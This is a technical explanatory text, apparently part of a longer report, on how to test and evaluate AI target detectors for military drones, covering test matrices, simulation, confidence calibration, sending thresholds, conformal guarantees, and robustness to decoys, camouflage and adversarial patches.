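The four tests pair snow with both distances and both cameras, and each distance with both cameras. No test combines snow, a distant target and camera B, so a detector that fails only under that combination will pass all four.

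The six-factor matrix contains 240 pairs of levels, and about 20 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. Those 20 cover at most 400 of the 1,280 triples, or 31%. Covering every triple takes 64 combinations, which may be worth the effort if the testers suspect that several mild problems will add up to a serious one.

Testing a combination of conditions once also doesn't measure how well the detector performs in it. Engineers developed combinatorial testing for ordinary software, where a faulty pair of settings usually causes the same failure every time. A detector, however, might miss 40% of distant tanks in snow and still find the one tank in the test. Suppose testers run 15 independent encounters in each of 20 combinations. If each factor has four levels, each level gets about 75 of the 300 encounters. If the system finds 68 of the 75 vehicles at one level, the 95% interval for its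 recall runs from about 82% to 96%. That is precise enough to reveal a severe weakness but not to confirm 90% recall.

The matrix also cannot reveal problems with factors that nobody listed. The example leaves out how much of the vehicle is visible and whether its turret is still attached, and adding another four-level factor would raise the total to 16,384 combinations. A few unplanned flights in which experienced soldiers choose the scenes may expose such gaps, but the results belong in a separate table because the scenes are not a random sample.

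Breaking results down by condition also produces false warnings. Six factors with four levels each give 24 separate results, so about one of their 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Testers should use new images to retest any condition that looks unusually bad or unusually good.

Choosing the test matrix takes skill, and a supplier who chooses it can avoid the detector's weak points. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has an independent assessment team that, among other services, selects operating conditions and lays out target scenes, according to AFRL's *COMPASE*. There is no general rule for when to stop testing. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), lists "how much test is enough?" among the questions that AI makes harder. It also advises testers to save data for later, because their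 first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

### Altering real photographs

Testers can fill a test matrix most cheaply by altering labelled photographs they already have. They add a small amount of blur, run the detector, then repeat with more blur until it fails. The vehicle stays in the same place, so the labels remain valid, and any change in the result must come from the alteration.

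CDAO's JATIC programme develops shared tools for testing AI models across the US Department of Defense, with an initial focus on image classification and object detection. One of them, the Natural Robustness Toolkit from the software company Kitware, alters images according to a model of the sensor, so testers can imitate a particular camera instead of applying an arbitrary filter. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* traces the toolkit to earlier research with NGA on how human and machine vision compare. The company describes its alterations as "validated", but a buyer should still ask for a comparison of the altered images with real pictures from the camera in question.

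Some conditions are easy to imitate by editing pictures. Shrinking a picture of a tank from 26 pixels to 13 gives a fair idea of how it would look at twice the distance, apart from the extra haze and shimmer in the air. Snow is harder to imitate. In *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), researchers added falling snow to pictures of people, and the accuracy of their neural network dropped from 73% to 58%. This suggests that flakes alone can reduce accuracy considerably, but drawing them on a finished picture doesn't reproduce how real snowfall dims the light, wets the lens and settles on whatever is below.

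Testers also have to decide how much image degradation a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases its requirements on human vision. If people can still recognise an object after a change in contrast or added frost, the machine should too. In one test with altered contrast, a classifier needed an accuracy of 99.6% to meet the requirement and reached an estimated 98.7%, so its estimated error rate was more than three times the allowed rate.

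This is a sensible minimum for a visible-light camera because it stops suppliers from dismissing ordinary bad pictures as unfair. It is less suitable as an upper limit, since a buyer may want a thermal detector to find faint targets that a tired operator would overlook.

Altered images cannot show the far side of a vehicle or restore detail that the original camera never recorded. They also add less evidence than the same number of new photographs would. If testers make 50 versions of each of 200 photographs, they have 10,000 images of only 200 scenes, and results from the same scene are correlated. JATIC's tools test the model alone, so a good result does not show whether the tracker will follow the vehicle or the software will put it in the right field.

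### Simulation and live trials

Simulation is the only practical way to test many of the combinations in a large matrix, but simulated images, like other synthetic test images, do not fully match real sensor data. At a 2023 event, the AFRL researcher David Gray named this mismatch as a challenge for target recognition in munitions (Doolittle Institute, 2023). Radar researchers can study it directly with the SAMPLE dataset, which contains matching pairs of synthetic and measured images.

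Seif, Sonanis, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose combining such sources of test data according to their fidelity, meaning how accurately each represents the real system and its surroundings. Their example is a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video, tracks them and marks them on a map. For people, they compare the original footage with two blurred versions. For vehicles, they compare a cheap Ryze Tello drone with a Parrot ANAFI, which has a sharper camera. They also show video-game scenes alongside combat footage.

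The most practical finding is that most wrong or missing detections in one test were near the edges of the picture. An average over the whole frame would have hidden this pattern. The operator could partly avoid the problem by keeping targets near the centre. The comparison between the two drones is harder to interpret because the ANAFI also offers better viewing angles, so a difference in the results could come from the angle as easily as from the camera.

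Seif and colleagues want all of these results to form one "body of evidence", with a record of the conditions and fidelity of each. They acknowledge that testers still need ways to quantify how the levels differ and how much the differences affect performance. Without these, testers cannot simply add 10,000 simulated successes to 50 live ones.

Savage's *UK develops test and evaluation capability for autonomous systems* describes a three-day demonstration of Britain's Project Zeus, held for Dstl at Radnor Range in Wales. The team built a synthetic copy of the range, used it to generate evidence about autonomous systems, and then checked that evidence in live tests. The Ministry of Defence called the demonstration successful and expects the approach to get new technology to soldiers faster. Savage gives no figures for how closely the simulated and live results agreed, so it is unclear how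 much live testing the synthetic range could replace.

To check the simulator convincingly, testers run it for a set of conditions before they fly, record the recall and false reports it predicts for each, and decide how large a difference from the live results they will accept. At least some of the live conditions must be ones that nobody used to adjust the simulator, since a simulator tuned to match last week's flights will naturally reproduce their results.

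The live sample also has to be large enough to show when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the simulator predicts 86% recall at 1,500 metres in haze, and the real system finds 39 of 50 vehicles, or 78%. The 95% interval is 64% to 88%, so the prediction could still be right. If the system finds 156 of 200, recall is still 78%, but the interval narrows to about 72% to 84%, which excludes the predicted 86%. Finding no significant difference in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

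A simulator that predicts the wrong error rates can still be useful if it ranks the conditions correctly by difficulty. If it correctly shows that haze causes more errors than low sun, the testers can spend more of their flying hours on haze. But they should take the error rates from the live flights, not from the simulator.

Live trials include effects that nobody thought to simulate. *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, a British government announcement from May 2025, describes a trial in which scientists and military personnel spent five days at Portland Harbour recording visible, infrared and radar data from ships, vehicles and aircraft. Recording several sensors in the same scenarios allows a fair comparison between them, but five days in one harbour cannot represent a year's weather.

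Repeated exercises can reveal problems that a single trial in good weather would not. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the Scarlet Dragon series, in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The exercises progress from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, and they fit into a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions.

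When live trials cannot cover a condition, the buyer has to decide whether simulation is enough to include it in the operating envelope. The risk may be acceptable for a modest change between tested points, such as 1,250 metres when the system has done well at 1,000 and 1,500. Given the lack of live results in falling snow and Maven's record in Ukraine, it is better to exclude snow until the system has been flown in it.

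## Confidence scores and the sending threshold

Even inside a well-tested operating envelope, the numbers of false reports and missed vehicles depend on the sending threshold and on what the confidence scores mean.

### Where the score comes from

For each box and class, the network first computes a raw number, the logit, which can have any positive or negative value. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

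score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. Training raises the score for boxes that match a labelled vehicle and lowers it for all others. Training includes no test of whether nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct on new images. A network that has nearly memorised its training images can still reduce its training error by moving the scores closer to 1, even if it makes as many mistakes as before on new images.

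Scores from different detectors may measure different things. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) note in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* that many recent designs combine the class score with an estimate of how well the box fits the object.

In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a test in which the confidence scores were far too high. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognition program first worked with a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant, and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, with a view from almost directly above, and searched for several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. A unit that trusted the scores would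 have expected about one report in ten to be false, when in fact about three in four were.

Simpson gave no sample size and did not define "accurate". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the 25% cannot be used as an error rate for a change of angle alone. Simpson blamed unsuitable training data, which explains the low accuracy. The high confidence was a separate failure, because anyone who had only the scores could not tell that the accuracy was low.

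### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if about 80% of its detections with scores near 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other score. It is overconfident if the share of correct detections is lower than the score, and underconfident if the share is higher. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the same model can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

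To measure calibration, testers sort detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. The table gives invented results for 1,000 detections.

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
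| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. With perfect calibration, every bin would lie on the diagonal. Here the first bin lies above it and the last three lie below. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

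expected calibration error = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.095

The top bin contains 80 false detections where its scores imply 20, and the system is most likely to send detections from this bin. The average gap of 9.5 percentage points does not show this, so testers should publish the whole table, or at least the bins above the sending threshold.

A low calibration error also doesn't make a detector useful. If the detector gave all 1,000 detections a score of 0.735, the share that are correct, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores could not separate good detections from bad ones. Detections that nobody would send can lower the error too. Oksuz and colleagues reduced the calibration error by adding dummy detections with a score of zero, which are perfectly calibrated because they are always wrong. Adding 9,000 such detections to the example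 would reduce the error from 9.5 points to less than one.

The number of bins also matters, because wide bins can hide local errors and narrow ones contain so few detections that chance dominates. As with error rates, a bin filled with detections from consecutive frames of one tank provides much less evidence than the same number of independent detections.

### Position and missed objects

Calibrating a detector is harder than calibrating a program that only names the object in a picture, because the detector must also get the object's position right. A score calibrated for boxes with an intersection over union of at least 0.5 may be too high for reports that have to be within 20 metres of the vehicle. Testers should count a detection as correct only if it would lead to a valid report.

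Oksuz and colleagues instead want the score to equal precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If 90% of the detections in a bin are correct and their average overlap is 0.8, the score should be 0.72. This lowers the score for inaccurate boxes, but someone who receives a score of 0.72 cannot tell whether the doubt is about the vehicle's existence or its position. A report would be clearer if it gave the probability that the detection is valid and a separate estimate of the position error.

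Overlap is an especially poor standard for tiny targets. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied thermal drone images in which a person covers 0.09% of the picture on average. As with distant tanks, a box that sits on the person can still fail the usual overlap rule if it is off by a pixel or two. When they trained a detector to match its scores to this rule, its calibration error rose slightly in all three groups of images, from 0.069 to 0.076 in the group with the weakest contrast. A standard based on the distance between the boxes gave better results. They measured this gain partly with the same distance used in training, but a separate check of the boxes' centres supported it.

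Calibration can also vary within an image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error grew towards the edges of the image and changed with the size of the bounding box. A detector that is calibrated on average may therefore be overconfident about small vehicles near the edge.

Missed objects have no confidence score. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) notes that calibration plots based only on true and false positives ignore the background, where the missed vehicles are. A detector could therefore miss half the tanks in view and still be perfectly calibrated on the rest.

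### Temperature scaling

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the detector. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before the sigmoid turns it into a score. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.60 becomes 0.55. Developers choose the temperature that makes the scores best fit the results on labelled images the detector was not trained on.

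Temperature scaling does not change the order of the detections, so it cannot help a detector that gives rocks higher scores than tanks. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, even if only 30% of detections with that score are correct. *Calibrated and Efficient Sampling-Free Confidence Estimation for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) adds that the method does not address the causes of overconfidence, such as noisy data.

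Two other methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can also correct scores of 0.5. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which converts each score into the share of detections with similar scores that were correct. It can correct almost any error in the scores as long as higher scores still mean a detection is more likely to be correct, but it needs more data.

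Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues tested these methods in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), using COCO, the collection of everyday pictures that the Binghamton team also used. Before correction, their detector had a calibration error of 12.8 points. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.9 and isotonic regression to 1.3. But when they fitted the isotonic correction on a different collection of everyday pictures, the error on COCO was 14.2, worse than with no correction. A supplier who says a detector "has been calibrated" should therefore say on which images. Recalibrating the Air Force program on more oblique views would probably not have corrected its scores for the view from above.

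### Choosing the threshold from costs

With calibrated scores, the sending threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a report would be valid, C_false the cost of sending a false report, and C_missed the cost of withholding a valid one. Sending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and withholding has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Sending is better when:

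(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If a false report and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false report is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) use the same rule for cars in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, where missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09.

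A high threshold can greatly reduce recall. In the invented example below, 130 vehicles come into view and the detector is calibrated. In the last column, each missed vehicle counts as 1 and each false report as 19.

| Sending threshold | Valid reports | False reports | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 117 | 53 | 69% | 90% | 1,020 |
| 0.50 | 102 | 18 | 85% | 78% | 370 |
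| 0.80 | 76 | 4 | 95% | 58% | 130 |
| 0.95 | 49 | 1 | 98% | 38% | 100 |

The threshold of 0.95 has the lowest cost, but the system then misses more than 60% of the vehicles. Sending nothing would have a cost of 130, so at a threshold of 0.80 the system is no better than if it were switched off. No threshold in the table meets the example requirement of 90% recall with at most two false reports. A buyer who needs both has to find a better detector or narrow the envelope.

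The table also shows that a threshold of 0.95 is stricter than a precision requirement of 95%, which a threshold of 0.80 already meets. The threshold sets a minimum score for every report the system sends, whereas precision is an average over all of them, so the many reports with scores near 1 can raise it even if some others are doubtful.

Commanders have to decide how harmful a false report is compared with a missed target, because engineers cannot work this out from test data. The answer depends on who receives the report, since a false one may waste a minute of an analyst's time or lead to an attack on a farm. One detector may therefore need different thresholds for different recipients.

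A single ratio also treats every false report as equally bad. Suppose a detection has a 96% chance of being a tank, a 3% chance of being a rock or a shed, and a 1% chance of being an ambulance. It passes the 0.95 threshold. If reporting an ambulance costs 1,000 times as much as missing a tank, the comparison changes:

cost of sending = 0.03 × 19 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10.6

cost of withholding = 0.96 × 1 = 0.96

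The system should withhold this detection. With the same chance of clutter, it should send the detection only if the chance that the object is an ambulance is below about 1 in 2,500. Checking that such small probabilities are calibrated would take thousands of encounters with ambulances, so this calculation cannot replace a separately tested limit on grave confusions.

Testers also have to calibrate the score that the system compares with the threshold, and this score may come from the tracker. If a tracker receives ten frames of the same warm rock, each with a score of 0.7, and treats the frames as independent evidence, it will calculate a probability of 0.9998 that the rock is a tank. The ten frames contain little more information than one, so reports can be far too confident even when the scores for single frames are calibrated.

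### When targets are rare

A score calibrated on one mix of images becomes wrong when targets are rarer, even if the camera and the vehicles stay the same. This happens because of the base-rate effect, which makes most reports false when few objects are targets. The effect is easiest to calculate using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose that half of the candidates in the calibration set are real targets, and that a score of 0.9 is calibrated there. The odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Since targets and non-targets were equally common, the whole factor of 9 comes from the image: this score is nine times as common among targets as among non-targets. If only 0.5% of the candidates in the field are targets, Bayes' rule gives:

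odds before seeing the score = 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = 1 ÷ 199

odds after seeing the score = 9 ÷ 199 ≈ 0.045

probability = 0.045 ÷ 1.045 ≈ 0.04

The same score of 0.9 now means a 4% chance of a real target. Applying the correction in reverse gives the original score that corresponds to a 95% chance in the field.

| Share of candidates that are targets | Real meaning of a score of 0.9 | Score needed for a 95% chance |
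|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.994 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9995 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.9997 |

A system that rounds its scores to two decimals would show 1.00 for both of the last two thresholds. Testers would also need many thousands of non-targets to establish that scores so close to 1 are meaningful.

The relevant figure is the share of real targets among the detector's candidate boxes, which is usually higher than their share among all objects in the landscape. Nobody knows it exactly before a mission. If it is 1% instead of 0.5%, the probability that a box with a score of 0.9 contains a real target doubles from 4% to 8%. The cautious choice is to set the threshold for the lowest plausible share.

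The correction also assumes that targets and non-targets each look as they did in the calibration set, and that only their proportions have changed. In a new region the sheds and rocks will look different too, so the factor of 9 no longer holds.

Testers can apply the same idea to a whole calibration set by weighting its examples differently. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes this for cases where the calibration data differ from the data in use, and warns that large weights may require larger samples. If a set has 1,000 targets and 1,000 non-targets, but only 0.5% of examples in the field are targets, each target counts as 0.01 and each non-target as 1.99. Collecting so many targets then adds little to the estimate of how many reports will be false.

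### Conformal methods

Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold or margin that limits the average error on new data. They work with any detector, however badly calibrated, and don't require knowledge of how the images are distributed.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For an armoured vehicle, the set might be "tank or self-propelled gun". This could be useful when deciding whether to send a report, since a set that includes "ambulance" is a good reason not to send it. Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error, such as the share of vehicles that the detector misses.

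To limit that share, testers need a calibration set of n labelled images that played no part in training. For each possible threshold, they calculate the share of vehicles missed in each image and average it over the images. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

(n × average share missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses every vehicle in the next image. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average share of vehicles missed can be at most 9.1%. With 19 images it can be at most 5.3%, and with fewer than nine no threshold qualifies.

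The guarantee is that the expected share of targets missed in a new image is at most 10%. This is an average over new images and over the calibration sets the testers might have drawn, so the detector may do much worse in fog than in clear air, and an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold at which the detector misses more than 10%. An acceptance test with a 95% confidence bound supports a stronger claim about the particular system the buyer will get.

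The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they are random draws from the same source. If the calibration images show summer fields, the guarantee does not apply in snow. Frames from a few long videos break the assumption even when the conditions match, because they resemble each other more than they resemble images from the next mission.

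*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to detectors in two stages, first choosing the confidence threshold, then calculating a margin to add around each box and a set of possible classes. The guarantee accounts for missed objects, which calibration plots leave out, but not for false detections. The method could therefore meet its limit with a threshold so low that the operator receives too many reports to handle.

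Limiting the share of false reports is mathematically harder than limiting missed vehicles. Lowering the threshold can never increase the number of missed vehicles, but it can raise or lower the share of false reports, as the zigzag in the precision-recall curve shows. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the standard method can fail badly for errors that can rise or fall as the threshold drops.

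Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a solution for classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of wrong answers stays below the chosen limit plus a correction, which depends on how far the threshold moves when the testers leave out one calibration example. They rank the examples by confidence and count the places it moves. If the largest move averages five places in a set of 1,000 and the limit is 5%, the correction is:

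2 × 0.95 × 5 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The testers could then guarantee an average of about 6% wrong answers, which is close to what a buyer of a reporting system wants. The guarantee still requires exchangeable data and does not cover vehicles that never became candidates.

Operators may also want to change the threshold during a mission, after seeing how many reports arrive. A guarantee for one threshold chosen in advance doesn't cover such a change. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops limits on the share of reports that are false. These limits hold for all thresholds at once, so users can choose a threshold afterwards.

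### Results under changed conditions

Most tests of these methods under changed conditions use road scenes. Taylor and colleagues took a detector trained on everyday pictures and set a limit of 20% missed objects. On real traffic photographs in bad weather, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

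The results at night were much worse. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of the objects. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. No headquarters could use a system that sent anywhere near that many false reports. Between 11 and 18% of the objects had no matching detection even with the threshold at 0.001, so the 20% limit left little room to raise it.

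Separate thresholds also require the system to know the weather, and Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog. They propose instead using the detector's internal outputs to estimate the probability that each detection is real, but they have not yet completed the full evaluation. The estimates were very well calibrated on ordinary driving images. In fog, however, detections with an estimated probability of about 9% were real 17% of the time, which shows that changed conditions can make scores too low as well as too high.

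Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, added conformal margins to boxes on three driving datasets. They trained one detector on the second dataset and also tested it on the third, which came from a different source. The margins were meant to make each box contain the true box at least 60% of the time, and even on the third dataset they did so in about 70% of cases. However, Ries and colleagues had used 80% of that dataset for calibration, and an army would need labelled images from a new region to calibrate the margins there in the same way. The margins also corrected fewer badly placed boxes on the third dataset, and Ries and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction cannot fully make up for a weaker detector.

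Whether a correction still works also depends on how the images change. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic corrections on ordinary images and tested them on changed ones, using a stricter measure that also counts the quality of the box. The calibration error fell from 18.5 to 10.0 points on street scenes with artificial fog, but rose from 16.4 to 17.2 on a separate collection of real pictures. A correction that works on edited photographs may therefore still fail on pictures from a new place.

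Two other studies deliberately altered the input. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a program that predicts safety from camera images. Standard corrections to its confidence scores became less accurate with darkness, blur and delay, and using the scores to distinguish altered inputs from normal ones was little better than chance. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested a method for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. The method adjusts the correction according to how common the detector's internal signals are in normal data, and it did better than standard methods on artificially damaged inputs.

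These newer methods are promising, but none of the tests involved a battlefield. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, concludes that calibration often fails in those settings and is difficult to restore without labelled local images. Before a unit moves to a new region, somebody should label a random sample of detections from that region and compare their scores with the share that are correct. If the threshold is meant to give 95% precision and 10 of 100 independent reports turn out to be false, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a system that met the target would produce 10 or more errors less than 3% of the time. Until this check is done, the scores can be used to rank detections for an analyst but should not appear in a report as probabilities.

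## Decoys, camouflage and deliberate attack

Unlike bad weather or new terrain, an opponent can mislead a detector deliberately, by putting out fake vehicles, hiding real ones or tampering with the detector's training data. Error rates from random trials do not measure this risk, because an opponent who finds a condition in which the detector fails can repeat it.

### Why random trials are a poor guide

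Suppose a trial has 1,000 independent encounters with tanks, and in 50 of them the tank stands under trees with a net over its hull. The system misses 40 of these 50 tanks but only 10 of the other 950. Its measured recall is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 93% to 96%. This result is valid for the trial's mix of encounters, but the enemy can deliberately change that mix. If the enemy parks every tank under trees and nets, recall falls to about 20%.

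More random trials would not show how well the detector copes with deliberate disguise. A disguise that occurs by chance in one scene in a million will almost certainly be absent from the test, but the enemy could have it on every vehicle a month later. The enemy has to discover it first, and how hard that is depends on their access to the detector. They can learn a little by noting which of their vehicles are attacked. If they capture a drone that carries the detector, they can run it as often as they like. If the supplier built the detector on a public model, they can test disguises on that model without capturing anything.

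The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025), a British call for research proposals, describes targets that hide, misrepresent themselves and alter their surroundings. According to the call, current software for managing sensors and combining their data is unfit for such targets because developers built most of it for benign settings. The call offers up to £1 million for better methods, with demonstrations due by the end of 2027.

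The table separates four threats, which need different tests.

| Threat | What it damages | Attacker knowledge to assume | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, such as inflatable tanks | The reported class, or existence if nothing is there | What a tank looks like to the sensor | Share of decoys reported as vehicles |
| Concealment, such as nets | Recall | The type of sensor | Drop in recall for the same vehicle, hidden and in the open |
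| Patterns optimised to mislead a model | Usually recall, sometimes class or existence | From a similar public model to a full copy of the detector and its defences | Change compared with an ordinary pattern of the same size |
| Corrupted training data or model files | Any part of a report, or recall | Access to the supply of data or software | Errors with and without the attacker's trigger |

### Decoys and concealment

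An enemy who uses decoys controls the base rate. Suppose a system reports 90% of tanks and 60% of decoys, and makes no other false reports. If the sector contains 20 real tanks and no decoys, precision is 100%. If the enemy adds 60 decoys, the system sends 18 valid reports and 36 false ones, and precision drops to 33%. A buyer should therefore set a maximum for the share of decoys that the system reports as vehicles, since this share doesn't depend on how many decoys the enemy uses.

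To measure how often the system reports decoys as targets, testers place decoys and real vehicles at surveyed points and record both at every distance and angle in the operating envelope. At long range, where a tank is only 13 pixels long, its image may be practically the same as that of a good inflatable copy, and no amount of training will then separate them. Raising the score required to send a report won't help either if the decoys score as high as the tanks.

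Combat footage is unreliable for this purpose, because the labellers may have mistaken decoys for tanks too.

When camouflage hides a vehicle, there is no false report to investigate, so testers have to measure the effect with paired trials, filming the same vehicle in the same place with and without a net. If the system reports 92 of 100 vehicles in the open and 41 of the same 100 under nets, netting has reduced recall by 51 percentage points. If the operating envelope excludes netted vehicles, these misses don't count against the system, but an enemy with enough nets can put its vehicles outside the envelope by covering them.

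A disguise can also make a military object look like a harmless one. *Drone built to look like bird evades detection in Air Force exercise* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that a crow-like drone with flapping wings evaded sensors at a US Air Force exercise in California in September 2026. A co-founder of Ornadyne, which makes the drone, said that both people and counter-drone systems can misclassify it as a bird. The Air Force's photo caption says the drone imitates a bird's flight profile to radars, so the result is not evidence about camera detectors. The event also exists mainly to support drone development and adoption. Edwards Air Force Base's *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2* (2026), on an earlier round, gives its aims as faster experimentation with small drones and faster entry to a list of approved models.

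The exercise makes it plausible that the disguise works, but measuring the miss rate would require a different test. Testers would fly the bird-like drone and an ordinary drone of the same size past the same sensors, because any small, quiet drone may escape notice even without a disguise. They would also record real birds, because a counter-drone system can catch more bird-like drones by reporting more birds. Birds are so much more common than drones that most of its reports could then be false.

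### Patterns optimised to mislead a model

An adversarial pattern is a picture whose colours a computer has adjusted so that a detector gives a lower score to the object carrying it. A person can still see the object clearly. Most research tests such patterns by digitally pasting them into photographs, which leaves out how printing, lighting and the camera change the pattern's appearance.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital and printed patterns, assuming the attacker has a full copy of the detector. The physical tests used three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and about 60 metres above a car park. A printed pattern on the roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal in the street and between 21% and 75% in the car park. Patterns laid on the ground around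 the car were less effective in the street, where confidence stayed at 43% and 75% of normal in the two tests. In the digital trials, the ground patterns had been more effective, cutting confidence by up to 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patterns. An evaluator who relied on the digital trials would therefore have picked the wrong attack as the worst case.

Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues (2022), so these may not be new measurements. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses street images from the same work, so it and Woo and Lee's paper should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

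ARMOR is a training method meant to make detectors resist such patterns. Wang and colleagues trained on 780 images from a fixed camera above a street and tested on 63 others. The table gives the average confidence for cars. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.5.

| Test | Original detector | Retrained on local images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital pattern made for the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
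| Digital pattern made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed pattern made for the original detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The printed pattern almost eliminated the original detector's response, and ARMOR restored most of it. But nobody printed a pattern designed to defeat ARMOR, so the 0.75 applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Average confidence is also a poor substitute for recall. If half the cars scored 0.95 and half scored 0.29, the average would be 0.62, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard half the cars.

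Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much weaker effect. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from nearly overhead, at distances equivalent to flying heights of up to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs of pictures taken within the range of heights they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. They conclude with 95% confidence that the decals' success rate is at most 13.3%, which is compatible with the 12.1% they measured in simulation.

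Even that limit is optimistic, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. Counting each pose once raises it to about 35%. The one success came at a distance shorter than the range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Their most useful contribution for evaluators is the control. Covering part of a vehicle with anything may cause a miss, so they also tested ordinary decals of the same size. In simulation, the optimised decal defeated one detector in 5.3% of cases and the control in 4.9%, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. Across the four detectors, the control accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Optimisation mattered more in the other two papers. In Woo and Lee's digital trials, for instance, a random roof pattern reduced confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the optimised one.

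Distance probably protects many military systems better than these results suggest. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' decal defeated a pixel-labelling model in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera looked more than 60 degrees away from straight down. The attack barely worked on the detectors, so they showed no clear trend with angle. With the example camera at 2 km, where each pixel spans 55 centimetres, Woo and Lee's roof pattern (about 1.2 by 0.8 metres) would cover roughly 2 by 1.5 pixels, too few to preserve much of its design. A drone 50 metres above its target lacks this protection, as does a system with a powerful zoom lens.

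### Corrupted data and model files

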